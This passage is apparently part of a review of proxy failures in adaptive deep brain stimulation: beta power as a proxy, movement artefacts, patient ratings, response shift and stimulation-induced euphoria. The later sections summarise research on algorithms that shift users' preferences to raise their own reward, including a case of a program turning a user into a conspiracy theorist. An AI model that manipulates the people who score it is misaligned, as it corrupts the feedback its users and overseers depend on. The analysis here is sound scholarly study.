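Small studies are better at showing that a conflict exists than at showing how common it is. Janwani and colleagues needed only one person to show that an exoskeleton can be most comfortable when it is switched off. To find out how many wearers experience this, and whether it changes with practice, researchers would have to repeat the measurements in many more people over months of ordinary use.

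## Recordings from adaptive brain stimulators

The exoskeletons and hearing aids in these studies were mostly tuned for an hour or a few weeks. Some brain implants for Parkinson's disease readjust themselves all day, for months or years, using a signal from the patient's brain. They can also record that signal, so researchers can check whether it still tracks symptoms well once treatment starts.

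Parkinson's disease gradually destroys brain cells that produce dopamine, which the brain needs to control movement. Patients become slow and stiff, and many have a tremor. The drug levodopa replaces some of the dopamine, but as the disease advances, each dose tends to wear off before the next. At its peak, a dose may also cause *dyskinesia*, involuntary writhing or jerking.

In *deep brain stimulation*, a surgeon places thin electrodes in a brain area that helps control movement, usually the subthalamic nucleus, and connects them to a pulse generator in the chest. A conventional stimulator delivers pulses at a constant strength, which can be too low when a patient's levodopa has worn off and too high an hour later, when the next dose takes effect.

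### How an adaptive stimulator works

An adaptive stimulator also uses its electrodes to record the brain's electrical activity. It uses this recording to calculate *beta power*, the strength of the activity at about 13 to 30 cycles a second (hertz). Beta power tends to be high when a patient is slow and stiff, and both levodopa and stimulation tend to reduce it. The device therefore uses beta power as a proxy for these symptoms.

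Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*, describe two common control rules. With a single threshold, the device raises stimulation when beta power crosses a set level, which lets it respond to brief bursts. With two thresholds, the device raises stimulation when beta power is above the upper threshold, lowers it when beta power is below the lower one, and holds it steady in between.

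In *At home monitoring of chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson’s disease*, Cui, Choi and colleagues (2026) treated a man in his sixties with two-threshold adaptive stimulation that could vary between 2.2 and 2.9 milliamps. The current rose by 0.05 milliamps a second, so it could go from the bottom of this range to the top in 14 seconds, while other devices take several minutes. It fell half as fast as it rose.

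This kind of controller exerts little optimisation pressure because it adjusts one setting over a narrow range and is designed to keep beta power within a band rather than minimise it. A program rewarded for the lowest beta power would probably leave stimulation at the maximum, even if that impaired the patient's speech or balance. Clinicians choose the frequencies, thresholds and limits, and revise them at later visits. Regulators have now approved adaptive stimulation, and Florin and Kühn (2026) report in *Adaptive deep brain stimulation in Parkinson disease* that it has entered routine clinical practice.

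### How well beta power tracks symptoms

van Wijk, de Bie and Beudel (2022), in *A systematic review of local field potential physiomarkers in Parkinson’s disease*, pooled the published correlations between beta activity and symptoms. They found that beta activity explained about 17% of the variation between patients in slowness and stiffness. Koeglsperger and colleagues put the figure for motor symptoms at 17% to 20%, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.41 to 0.45.

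Even this may be too high, because a pooled average has to leave out studies that found no significant correlation and didn't report its size. Gerster, Waterstraat and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond beta rhythms*, combined recordings from 119 patients and found a correlation of only 0.26 between symptoms and power in the lower part of the beta range, which explains about 7% of the variation. They calculate that a study would need at least 116 patients for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of this size. The median earlier study had 13, which helps explain why 17 correlations in the literature were significant and 22 were not.

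These figures compare different patients, whereas a stimulator has to follow one patient over time. Busch, Kaplan and colleagues (2025), in *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson’s disease*, set thresholds individually for seven patients, and the upper threshold ranged from 225 to 3,160 in the device's units. Suppose one patient's beta power is 300 when he moves well and 600 when he is slow, while another's is 1,500 and 3,000. If the first patient has the more severe disease, comparing the two would suggest that higher beta power means milder disease. Yet each patient's beta power doubles when his symptoms worsen, so a device with individual thresholds could treat both well.

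Conversely, patients with severe disease might have higher beta power on average, even though each patient's own reading hardly changes between good and bad hours. The reading could then give a device almost no information about how a patient is doing at a given moment.

Gerster and colleagues compared the two sides of each patient's brain, since Parkinson's disease usually affects one side of the body more. Beta rhythms were not reliably stronger on the worse side. This comparison removes differences between people, but it doesn't follow anyone through the day. *Subthalamic beta bursts correlate with dopamine-dependent motor symptoms in 106 Parkinson’s patients* (2023) found that patients whose beta power fell more after medication tended to get more relief. *Subthalamic beta dynamics mirror Parkinsonian bradykinesia months after neurostimulator implantation* (2017) found that when patients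 repeated a movement, changes in their pace were related to changes in their own beta power. These two studies support using beta power to track a patient, but neither followed patients through ordinary days at home.

### What stimulation does to the signal

For *Device-embedded accelerometry complements neural signals for tracking parkinsonian motor states*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026) collected over 1,900 hours of recordings from 11 patients, mostly during their normal lives at home. About 986 hours came from before stimulation began and 915 from at least five months afterwards. The patients wore a monitor on each wrist that scored slowness and dyskinesia every two minutes.

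The researchers separated beta power into an *aperiodic* part and a *periodic* part. On a graph of brain activity by frequency, power slopes down smoothly from low frequencies to high ones. This slope is the aperiodic part, which comes from activity with no regular rhythm. The periodic part is the bump that rises above the slope where many neurons fire in rhythm. Total beta power, which most adaptive stimulators use, includes both parts.

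Before stimulation, the bump grew and the slope sank as patients became slower. The average correlation with slowness was 0.26 for periodic power in the low beta range and −0.08 for total power in the same range. If the bump grows by three units while the slope beneath it sinks by three, total power stays the same and the device can't detect that the patient has become slower. This weakness in the measure existed before any device acted on it, so it isn't yet an example of Goodhart's law.

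Stimulation weakened the link between symptoms and the better of the two measures. Most hemispheres still had some significant link between brain signals and symptoms, but Liu, Yao and colleagues report that these links became markedly weaker and less consistent, especially for periodic beta power in the subthalamic nucleus. More of the correlations also pointed in opposite directions from one hemisphere to another. The paper plots the correlations for each hemisphere but doesn't give an average loss. The aperiodic signal in the subthalamic nucleus and periodic power in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, were affected less.

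This looks like the causal failure that Manheim and Garrabrant describe, in which an intervention changes how the proxy relates to the goal. Stimulation suppresses the beta rhythm directly, so a low reading may mean only that the stimulator is on. However, at least part of the result has a more ordinary explanation. If stimulation keeps beta power low, the readings vary less, which usually weakens a correlation even when the underlying relationship is unchanged. The researchers also recorded from fewer channels during stimulation. Under either explanation, the readings have become less informative for a device that has to act on them.

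The stimulation in this study was continuous, so the recordings test what happens to a proxy when treatment acts on it, but not what happens when the proxy also controls the treatment. A closed loop could weaken the correlation further even if it worked as intended. A good thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees in all weather, so nobody could guess the weather from the room's temperature, though they might from the amount of fuel used. Similarly, a stimulator that controlled beta power perfectly would leave no correlation between beta power and symptoms, and a researcher would have to look at how much stimulation it delivered instead.

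Scafa, de Seta and colleagues (2026), in *Activity-dependent adaptive deep brain stimulation improves gait in Parkinson’s disease*, found a similar problem in programs trained to recognise from brain recordings whether a patient was sitting, standing or walking. In 18 patients off treatment, the programs scored an average of 66.5% on a measure that accounts for both missed and false detections. When the same patients received levodopa and stimulation, the score fell to 38.2%, not much better than guessing among three activities. Programs trained on recordings made during treatment scored 63.4%, so those recordings still contained the information, but in a different form. The drop reflects the combined effect of levodopa and stimulation, but it gives designers reason to validate a signal under the treatment it will control.

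A motion sensor might be a more reliable guide. Most of Liu, Yao and colleagues' patients had one in their chest implants, and it predicted the wrist scores better than the brain signals did, both with and without stimulation. The comparison favoured the sensor unfairly, because the wrist scores are also based on movement. Even when the researchers combined it with all the brain signals, their best model explained only 29% of the variation in slowness before stimulation and 25% during it. A device that relied on movement alone might also mistake a patient reading in an armchair for one struggling to move.

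### Better ratings and persistent walking problems

Busch and colleagues switched eight patients from continuous stimulation to a commercial adaptive system with two thresholds. The patients filled in short questionnaires at home several times a day, for about two weeks in each mode. Average well-being rose from 5.92 to 6.73 points (p = 0.007). Ratings of general movement also rose, though not quite significantly, while dyskinesia and tremor stayed about the same. Well-being improved in all seven patients who completed the comparison, and the improvement was statistically significant in three. The eighth found the extra programming visits too burdensome and went back to continuous stimulation.

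The patients knew which mode they were using, and they had put a lot of effort into adaptive mode, with an average of nearly eight programming visits each. Either could have raised their ratings of it. They answered only 59% of the questionnaires in continuous mode and 50% in adaptive mode. If they were more likely to skip a questionnaire on a bad day, the average ratings would be too high, possibly more so for adaptive mode.

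One patient, Subject 6, rated both well-being and general movement higher on adaptive stimulation but returned to continuous stimulation. Adaptive stimulation hadn't improved the patient's walking, which was still impaired, with recurring episodes of *festination*, in which steps become short and hurried. A program that chose between the two modes by well-being ratings would have kept the adaptive one, against the patient's decision.

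Scafa and colleagues describe a similar patient, who had used beta-controlled stimulation for three months and was satisfied with it overall. His right leg still felt weak and he tired quickly when walking, so he often overrode the device to turn up the stimulation. This helped his walking but made his dyskinesia worse. When the researchers set his implant to change the stimulation only when it detected walking, his steps became longer and his endurance improved.

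Both cases show that a general rating can improve while an important symptom stays the same, as happens when a proxy leaves something out. They don't show that adaptive stimulation caused the walking problem, because both patients already had it. Beta power may not capture walking either. *Adaptive deep brain stimulation for dynamic gait control in Parkinson’s disease* (2026) reports a small trial that used brain signals tied to the phases of each step instead of beta power. Three patients completed its blinded comparison over several days, and they fell less often with adaptive stimulation than with continuous stimulation.

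### How a false reading could feed on itself

A more dangerous failure could occur if the device mistakes movement for beta activity. Busch and colleagues describe how this might happen in a patient who is already overtreated:

1. A dose of levodopa reaches its peak, and the patient develops dyskinesia.
2. The movements create electrical interference, or an *artefact*, in the recording. It covers a wide range of frequencies, including the beta range.
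3. The device measures high beta power, although the real beta rhythm may be low.
4. Once the reading passes the upper threshold, the device raises stimulation.
5. Stronger stimulation makes the dyskinesia worse, which creates more interference and keeps the reading high.

Stimulation would then climb to the upper limit and stay there until the movements subsided. With the settings that Cui and colleagues used, the climb would take at most 14 seconds. The device would therefore increase stimulation when the patient needs less.

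The device raises stimulation to lower the beta reading, but the reading goes up. This isn't reward hacking, because the device fails even on its own proxy. It is closer to a combination of extremal and causal failure. The usual relationship between the reading and the symptoms no longer holds when the patient is moving violently, and the device's response then makes the movement worse.

Researchers have confirmed the early steps. *Diurnal modulation of subthalamic beta oscillatory power in Parkinson’s disease patients* (2022) found that common movements, especially of the head, raised the implant's readings above their resting level. In Subject 2, one of Busch and colleagues' patients, the reading rose during walking and the device increased stimulation, which fell again when the patient stopped walking. A clinic test confirmed that most of the rise in the reading was artefact.

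The evidence for the last step is weaker. Strong stimulation can cause dyskinesia, and four of the eight patients had periods of it while clinicians were still adjusting their devices. Busch and colleagues say that artefacts must be considered as a possible cause, but they didn't record a complete cycle in which dyskinesia raised stimulation and the stimulation then worsened the dyskinesia. Subject 2's episode also ended without intervention because the patient could stop walking, whereas patients can't stop dyskinesia at will.

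The clinicians set Subject 2's device to control both sides from the hemisphere with less interference, lowered the maximum stimulation, and made the device respond only after the reading had been high for 3.6 seconds. The delay filters out brief movements, such as turning the head, but not longer ones, such as walking down a corridor. Koeglsperger and colleagues consider the built-in protections of current implants, such as smoothing and limits on stimulation, insufficient against movement artefacts.

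Less dramatic errors were also common. At the first follow-up, stimulation was stuck at its upper or lower limit in 6 of the 16 hemispheres, so it was not adapting. In three hemispheres, beta power drifted over several days and the thresholds no longer fit. One patient's thresholds came from a short recording in the clinic and were too high for ordinary life, so stimulation stayed at its minimum while the patient still had symptoms.

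### The evidence in favour

Despite these problems, patients have generally done well on adaptive stimulation. *The somato-cognitive action network in parkinsonian gait dysfunction and closed-loop neuromodulation* (2026) describes an early experiment by Little and colleagues in which eight patients tried both adaptive and continuous stimulation shortly after surgery. Examiners who didn't know which kind was on found that arm and hand symptoms improved by 49.7% with adaptive stimulation and 30.5% with continuous. The adaptive device was also on for about 56% less time.

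The largest trial, ADAPT-PD, enrolled 68 patients in the United States, Canada and Europe who were already stable on continuous stimulation. *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025) reports its results. Patients who tolerated both the single-threshold and the dual-threshold mode used each for 30 days, in random order and without knowing which was which. Those who tolerated only one used that one. Patients could then continue with an adaptive mode for another ten months.

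The main measure was *good on-time*, the hours a day when a patient's symptoms are well controlled without troublesome dyskinesia, recorded in the patient's diary. A patient met the goal by losing less than two hours of it a day compared with continuous stimulation, a limit the researchers chose after the trial began. For the trial to succeed, at least half of the patients in each mode had to meet the goal, and 91% did so with two thresholds and 79% with one. Nearly all the side effects of stimulation resolved during the adjustment phase, and the device caused no serious harm during follow-up.

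This is good evidence that most patients who tolerate adaptive stimulation don't lose much by switching to it. It is weaker evidence that they benefit, since a patient who lost an hour and a half of good time a day would still count as a success. According to Koeglsperger and colleagues, good on-time rose by an average of about 1.4 hours a day, mainly in the dual-threshold mode, but the standard deviation was 3 hours. Compared with continuous stimulation, 22 patients did better and 13 did worse in the dual-threshold mode, while 13 did better and 16 did worse in the single-threshold mode.

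The trial randomised the order of the adaptive modes but not the choice between adaptive and continuous stimulation. Patients knew when they had switched, so their diaries may partly reflect what they hoped for. The trial also lost many of the patients for whom the proxy worked badly. About a third of those enrolled dropped out of the analysis because they couldn't tolerate adaptive stimulation or their brain signal was too poor. *Chronic Adaptive DBS Provides Similar "On" Time with Trend of Improvement*, an early abstract, reports that 98% of participants chose to remain on adaptive stimulation, which is 44 of the 45 who got that far, or 65% of the 68 who enrolled.

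Cui and colleagues compared adaptive and continuous stimulation in more detail in one patient. He took no medication for his Parkinson's disease, so his symptoms depended on stimulation alone. After the researchers set up his implant, he had four weeks of adaptive stimulation on the left side of his brain and then four weeks of continuous stimulation, without knowing which was on. Each afternoon he pressed two levers alternately for 30 seconds with each hand, as fast and as regularly as he could, and a computer scored his performance.

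During the day, his beta power was higher on adaptive stimulation, probably because the average stimulation was about 7.5% weaker. Adaptive stimulation was the worse treatment by beta power alone, but his right hand, which the left side of the brain controls, scored slightly better on it, averaging 81.2 against 76.4 on continuous stimulation. He had tremor in 7.4% of the tests on adaptive stimulation, compared with 28% on continuous. His scores held steady during the adaptive weeks and declined during the continuous ones.

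The difference in average scores is about one and a half times its standard error, so it could easily be chance. Adaptive stimulation also came first, and he may have grown bored with the task. But his left hand, whose stimulation never changed, performed about the same throughout, which counts against boredom. Clinical examinations at the end of each phase found similar symptoms. The case is too small to show that adaptive stimulation is better, but it suggests that a small rise in beta power needn't make a patient worse. A program that treated every such rise as a failure would have given him more stimulation without a clear need.

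### Why patients prefer one mode to another

If beta power can mislead, a device might instead follow the patient's preference, but in ADAPT-PD preferences often disagreed with the diaries. Koeglsperger and colleagues report that about 45% of patients preferred adaptive stimulation even though they had fewer hours of good on-time with it. They suggest that these patients may have valued something the diary did not record, such as steadier symptoms, fewer side effects at a particular time of day or a greater sense of control. The patients might also have expected the newer treatment to be better, and stimulation can lift mood, sometimes to euphoria.

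*Beyond UPDRS* (Marceglia, Isaias and colleagues, 2025) reports on eleven patients who used adaptive and continuous stimulation for two weeks each, in random order, and then chose between them. They didn't know which was which, so expectation is less likely to have influenced their choices. Nine chose adaptive stimulation and two continuous. If each patient had chosen by coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time.

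The researchers then checked whether two standard measures, a clinician's examination of movement and good on-time from a three-day diary, could explain the choices. For each, they used the smallest change that usually matters to patients, which is 4.83 points on the examination and two hours a day in the diary. Of the nine patients who preferred adaptive stimulation, six had improved by that much on the examination and only three in the diary.

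Marceglia and colleagues also tried adding the two measures. A patient who improved by 2.5 points on the examination and gained an hour of good time would have about half of a meaningful change on each, or one in total. This combined score agreed with seven of the nine choices, only one more than the examination alone, and matched the choice of only one of the two patients who preferred continuous stimulation. The researchers devised the score for these 11 patients, so it would need testing on others before anyone used it to choose a treatment.

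## When treatment changes the patient who rates it

Parkinson's patients may prefer adaptive stimulation because they move better or just because it lifts their mood, and a device that learns from ratings can't distinguish the two. Suppose a patient with chronic pain rates it 8 out of 10 before a stimulator changes its settings and 5 afterwards. The program records a three-point improvement whatever the reason for the change. The new settings may have treated the cause of the pain, or they may have left the cause alone but made the patient feel less pain, or feel cheerful enough not to mind it. The patient may also feel exactly the same but now reserve an 8 for something worse, or be just as sore but less inclined to complain.

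In *Yes, we can! But should we?*, an essay on reshaping experience through the brain, Fekete (2026) warns that a controller rewarded for reducing reported distress might make the person less willing to report the distress instead of relieving it.

### When the standard moves

*Response shift* is a change in what a person's self-rating means. Most researchers use a 1999 definition by Sprangers and Schwartz, which, according to *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures*, covers three kinds of change. In *recalibration*, the patient's internal standard moves, so the same pain gets a different number. In *reprioritisation*, the patient weighs the parts of a broad question differently. Someone who can no longer run may start to judge quality of life mostly by sleep and company. In *reconceptualisation*, the patient redefines what they are rating,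 for example by coming to think of health as independence rather than freedom from symptoms.

The term "response shift" comes from research on education. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* describes how Howard and colleagues coined it in 1979 to explain the results of a programme intended to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, but in interviews they endorsed the programme as beneficial. Howard and colleagues suggested that it had changed the standard by which participants judged themselves. Participants may have learned to notice dogmatism they used to overlook. A response shift can therefore hide a benefit as well as create a false one, and software that adjusted the training to lower these self-ratings would have abandoned a programme its participants valued.

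Howard and colleagues proposed a check called the *then-test*. After treatment, people rate their present state and then rate again how they were before it, presumably by the same standard. The difference between the original rating and the new rating of the same period is the response shift. *Patient-Reported Outcomes Measurement in Radiation Oncology* gives the example of Bill, who rates his pain 8 before radiotherapy and 5 afterwards. When he sees the two scores side by side, he decides that the earlier pain was really a 6. By his present standard, the pain has fallen by one point, and recalibration accounts for the other two. A device that relied on the original scores would record three times that improvement.

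But the then-test depends on memory, and a treatment that lifts mood might also change how bad patients remember their earlier pain being. In that case, the test would replace one bias with another.

Ordinary recovery can also change the standard patients use to rate how they are doing. *Testing for response shift in treatment evaluation of change in self‐reported psychopathology* notes that psychiatric patients may answer the same questions differently after treatment because they have recovered, think more clearly or have learned about their illness. *Response shifting*, a synthesis of 14 studies that used qualitative methods such as interviews, found that patients compared themselves with their own earlier health, with people in poorer health and with what they had expected. These comparisons are reasonable, but they become a problem when a program searches for higher scores, because it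 would count a higher score as a success even if the patient had only lowered their expectations.

### Euphoria from a change of settings

Brain stimulation can change a rating much faster than recovery can. *Elevated Mood Induced by Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation* (Coutinho, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) describes a 73-year-old man with Parkinson's disease who became impulsive after clinicians adjusted his stimulator to control a tremor. They later repeated the changes on video and measured his mood with a questionnaire on which higher scores mean a worse mood. He scored 51 on his usual settings and 43 when they raised the voltage on the right side. When they then switched on one more electrode contact on the left, at 2.5 volts, his score fell to −4. He felt ecstatic, paced about, squatted in a corner and grabbed an examiner by the leg. His score rose to 46 after they restored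 his usual settings.

A program that tuned the stimulator to improve this mood score would have kept the extra contact on. The patient was ambivalent about an earlier episode in which he had grabbed a waitress in a restaurant, and spoke of "doing things he wanted to do but also did not want to do". In the clinic, he had denied feeling euphoric while he was unable to stop laughing. Coutinho and colleagues decided against further tests because he was in significant distress, which his score of −4 did not reflect.

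Doctors also use stimulation experimentally for severe obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), in which people have intrusive thoughts that cause anxiety and feel driven to repeat acts such as washing or checking. *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* (de Haan, Rietveld and colleagues, 2015) reports interviews with 18 patients who had electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system. Seven had experienced *hypomania*, unusually high mood and energy milder than mania. It followed changes of settings, usually an increase in voltage, and lasted about two days. Most enjoyed it and wished it had lasted longer, though two found it a bit too much.

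Many of the patients also worried little about other changes in themselves, including unwelcome ones. One man had become sloppy and, to his own and his family's surprise, didn't care. Some had become more aggressive in traffic but realised it only when other people told them. Several said their partners were much less enthusiastic about the changes than they were. Treatment may therefore reduce the worry that would otherwise lead a patient to complain. But patients with OCD also need to worry less, and de Haan and colleagues recommend that therapists check whether a patient's relaxed attitude is appropriate or too careless.

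In 2012, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik and two colleagues published a case in which a patient's ratings changed with the voltage of his brain stimulator. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, an extract from a book by Lone Frank, retells it. The patient, a 33-year-old man with OCD and severe anxiety, had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, and Synofzik was resetting the stimulator after a battery change. At each voltage, the man rated his well-being and anxiety out of 10. His well-being was about 2 and his anxiety 8 at 1 volt, then 3 and 6 at 2 volts. At 4 volts, his well-being reached 10, his anxiety disappeared, and he compared the feeling to being high on drugs. At 5 volts, he called it "fantastic but a bit too much", and his anxiety jumped to 7.

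Synofzik and the patient agreed on 3 volts, which put the patient near a normal level on both scales. The next day the patient asked for a higher setting so that he could be a little happier in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, and the patient eventually stopped coming to his check-ups.

A program that used both ratings would have avoided 5 volts but chosen 4, because nothing in the ratings counted against 4 volts. Synofzik objected that a person needs room for ordinary changes of mood, which the man had not been asked to rate. The test was also too short to show whether weeks at 4 volts would have harmed him.

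### Patients and animals at the controls

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a patient who controlled her own brain stimulation. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) reproduces part of the case report. The patient, aged 48, had an electrode in her right thalamus, a deep part of the brain that relays sensation, to relieve chronic pain. Stimulation also produced erotic sensations. At her worst, she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She tampered with the device to get a stronger current and developed a chronic ulcer on the finger she used to turn the dial. Later she had frequent attacks of anxiety and became almost completely inactive. Portenoy and his co-authors concluded that the case establishes the potential for addiction to deep brain stimulation.

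If a manufacturer had used hours of stimulation as a proxy for pain relief, this patient would have looked like a great success. But her behaviour showed conflicting preferences. At times she begged for someone to limit her access to the stimulator, and each time she soon demanded it back.

Frequent use of a brain stimulator is not always a sign of pleasure. The 1963 study *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, which describes two patients, reports that people will stimulate parts of their brains at a high rate for other reasons.

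Such cases recall a line of animal experiments that Fekete summarises. Olds and Milner found in 1954 that rats would repeatedly press a lever to stimulate parts of their own brains. According to the review *Brain stimulation and reward* (1979), animals sometimes do this to the point of exhaustion. In a 1965 study by Routtenberg and Lindy, animals given access only during restricted daily sessions neglected food for stimulation. Frank and colleagues later found that rats that had starved themselves under limited access stopped doing so when given continuous access to both food and stimulation.

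Fekete concludes that direct stimulation of the reward system doesn't inevitably destroy an animal's concern for survival, and that the choices the experimenter offers make a difference. In a short session, time a rat spends at one lever leaves less for the other, whereas a rat with all day can use both. So a designer can't predict from the strength of the reward alone what a patient will neglect. Unlimited access can still be unsafe for people, as Portenoy and colleagues' patient shows.

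### How common these effects are

Case reports can show that something is possible, but not how often it happens. Doctors publish the striking cases, and a report on one patient can't show how many others used the same device without trouble. The 18 patients with OCD can't be used to estimate a rate either, because de Haan and colleagues chose them to cover as many different experiences as possible, and therapists recommended some because their experiences were unusual. Seven cases of hypomania among these 18 could be far above the usual proportion. The study also had no control group, so it can't separate the effects of stimulation from those of recovering by other means.

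Figures from larger groups vary widely. Coutinho and colleagues report elevated mood in about 4% to 15% of Parkinson's patients with electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2017), in *Programming for Stimulation-Induced Transient Nonmotor Psychiatric Symptoms*, reviewed 454 such patients at a hospital in Shanghai and found only 11 with psychiatric symptoms caused by stimulation. Five had hypomania, two had unexplained euphoria or laughter, and the others had crying spells, disorientation or hallucinations. An earlier study had reported psychiatric symptoms in 28.6% of its patients. Wu and colleagues think the difference may reflect their lower voltages (at most 3.3 volts) and stricter criteria for counting a case. They also advise clinics to teach families the signs, since patients may not recognise them.

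Clinicians in these studies tried to avoid such settings and changed them when symptoms appeared. A program that maximised mood ratings would move towards those settings. The beta-controlled stimulators now in use respond to a brain rhythm rather than to mood, so their safety record can't show how often a rating-controlled device would make its users euphoric.

### A preference that follows the device

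Slower changes in what a patient likes are harder to see than euphoria. El-Mhamdi and Hoang model a user whose stated preference drifts towards whatever an algorithm has offered before. The stated preference is a weighted average:

stated preference = (*w* × original preference + sum of past exposures) / (*w* + number of exposures)

The weight *w* measures how firmly the user holds the original preference. Suppose a patient originally prefers a stimulation level of 0 on some scale, *w* is 10, and the device delivers level 2 ten times. The stated preference becomes (10 × 0 + 10 × 2)/(10 + 10) = 1. After 90 exposures, it would be 1.8. If the designer then asked which level the patient preferred, the answer would mostly reflect the level the device had delivered.

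The shift depends heavily on the weight. If *w* were 50, ten exposures would move the preference only to 0.33, but if *w* were 5, they would move it to 1.33. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a designer who assumes a weight of 50 when the true weight is 5. In each of 100 rounds, the algorithm offers something, the user asks for more or less of it, and the algorithm adjusts its next offer. They tried 100,000 versions of the algorithm that differed in how far they adjusted. Across these versions, scores under the assumed and true weights had a correlation of 0.8. But the version that scored highest under the assumed weight, with 61,099 points, earned only 986 under the true weight. The best version under the true weight earned 56,539.

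The scoring rule exaggerates the collapse, because a perfect match between the offer and the stated preference earns 100,000 points in a single round, while a gap of 0.1 earns only about 100. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say the example isn't compelling evidence that Goodhart's law applies in practice. But it does show that a test which understates how changeable the user is can select a very poor algorithm.

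The model also measures satisfaction against the user's shifted preference. If the device had moved a patient's preference from 0 to 1.8, he would count as fully satisfied at 1.8, however much he would once have disliked it. How well the algorithm predicts him does not settle whether this should count as success.

### When a program can influence its own reward

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) take up that question in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, one fixed reward function scores every action. In their version, the score also depends on the person's current "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The program's actions can change that state, so the same person can score the same action badly today and well next month.

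In their example, a program can show conspiracy theories to Bob. He scores the first showing at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each later showing at +100. After three showings, the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a program that adds up Bob's scores as they come in will choose to change him if it plans at least three steps ahead. It does this because the changed Bob gives higher scores, not because it aims to deceive him.

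Shortening a program's planning horizon helps only with some kinds of influence. A program that never plans ten steps ahead can't learn to carry out a ten-step change, and it may not pursue a change if the reward comes late. But a program with a short horizon also doesn't account for harm that develops slowly. The man with OCD would have given 4 volts a perfect score at once, so a program that considered only his next rating would still have chosen it.

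Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose judgement a program should follow, and they find a weakness in each.

| Judgement the program follows | Weakness |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Rewards making the person easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| The person's at the start | Can lock in a view the person has good reason to change |
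| The views the person would have held without the program | Gives up on improving those views, and may still change the person |
| The person's at each moment, as long as the person's views develop as they would have anyway | May allow little except doing nothing |
| The person's at the next step only | Misses later harm, and some influence takes only one step |
| One version of the person, chosen as the right one | Somebody has to choose it |
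| Every version's, so that none is worse off than without the program | May allow only doing nothing |

The last rule could suit a device designed to be cautious. Suppose a device has two settings, the second of which causes euphoria. The patient scores each against no stimulation, once as he is before treatment and once as he would be after living with the euphoric setting. The first setting scores 3 from the earlier self and 4 from the later self, while the euphoric setting scores −2 and 10. The euphoric setting has the higher total, 8 to 7, but the last rule excludes it because the earlier self would prefer no stimulation. If the euphoric setting were the only one available, the device would have to stay off.

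These invented cases show that each rule can fail, but not how often it would fail with patients. Carroll and colleagues also assume that everyone knows how each version of the person would score each action. They argue that this assumption strengthens their conclusion, because the versions still disagree even when nobody is uncertain about what each one wants.

### The earlier self and the later self

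Doctors have already had to choose between making a patient happy and treating her complaints. In *Health, Happiness and Human Enhancement*, Schermer (2011) discusses a young woman whom the psychiatrist Damiaan Denys was treating for OCD with deep brain stimulation. Her compulsions hadn't improved, but one setting suddenly made her very happy, and she asked him to leave it on. He switched the device off, explaining that his job was to relieve her complaints, not to make her happy.

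One could side with the woman before the operation, who presumably wanted to be rid of her compulsions, or with the woman who had just found out how the new setting felt. Fekete thinks that neither can always have the final say. If the earlier self had an absolute veto, people could never choose a change whose value they can appreciate only afterwards. But almost any intervention could look successful if the later self always decided, even one that left a person indifferent to everything they used to love. Fekete writes that the later contentment is "part of the outcome to be judged, not an independent audit of ...".

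Even if a perfect model could predict that the young woman would love the new setting, someone would still have to decide how much that should count. Fekete proposes consulting the person throughout treatment and leaving disagreements between their earlier and later judgements open to reconsideration, but never continuing treatment the person refuses. Fekete works for a company that measures and models brain activity but doesn't currently sell stimulators.

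Schermer gives the later self more authority, treating a patient's choices as her own if she understands that stimulation changed her outlook and she identifies with the new outlook. Merkel and colleagues set a stricter test, requiring the patient to have approved of the change beforehand. But Schermer also distinguishes feeling happy from having a life that goes well. A woman who still can't work or see friends because of her compulsions may feel wonderful without being much better off. Schermer therefore thinks switching off the device was probably justified, but allows that an informed patient with no better option might reasonably prefer artificial happiness to realistic misery.

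### Why the present report still matters

Clinicians should not discount what patients say once treatment has begun, because relying on a symptom scale alone can mislead them. Some of de Haan and colleagues' patients had hardly improved on the standard OCD scale, on which a patient counts as a responder only after a drop of at least 35%. Yet they said their lives had become much more liveable, and for some this was the difference between being suicidal and not. Others had improved on the scale but were still suffering badly.

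The patient's judgement before treatment isn't neutral either. Someone who has spent twenty years avoiding other people's toilets and coffee cups may have little idea what to want from life without the compulsions. One patient said she was only now finding out what she wanted, as opposed to what the compulsions wanted. Giving her present judgement no authority would mean deferring to her earlier judgement, which the illness had shaped.

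Some disagreements between reports and scores remain hard to interpret. *Deep Brain Stimulation in Early-Stage Parkinson's Disease* followed up patients 11 years after they joined a trial. The participant whose score on a quality-of-life questionnaire had worsened most was highly satisfied with having had stimulation early and believed it had slowed his disease. The questionnaire may not have measured something he valued, or he may have credited the stimulator with slowing a decline that would have been no faster without it.

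A patient's report is usually the best evidence of how they feel now. It is weaker evidence that a change has been good for them, especially when the device may have altered their mood, memory or standards. A request to stop is evidence too, but it is also a refusal of treatment. Abdelnaim, Lang-Hambauer and colleagues (2023), in *Deep brain stimulation for treatment resistant obsessive compulsive disorder*, report on a patient whose OCD score had fallen by 90%. Some weeks after she left hospital, her depression worsened, she began vomiting, and she asked them to stop the stimulation or remove the electrodes. They found no clear link between her decline and the stimulation but switched it off. Three months later, she asked them to turn it back on.

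## Randomised trials: adaptive ventilators and neurofeedback

Doctors could not tell whether stimulation had caused that patient's decline, because nobody knew how she would have fared without it. A randomised trial can show whether a device causes harm in a group, though not in one particular person. Researchers assign the device at random, so the groups should be alike on average in every other respect, including those nobody thought to measure. If one group then does worse by more than chance would explain, the device is probably responsible. Researchers can also record the proxy and the outcome in the same patients under the same treatment, which makes a trial the strongest test of whether improving the proxy improves the outcome.

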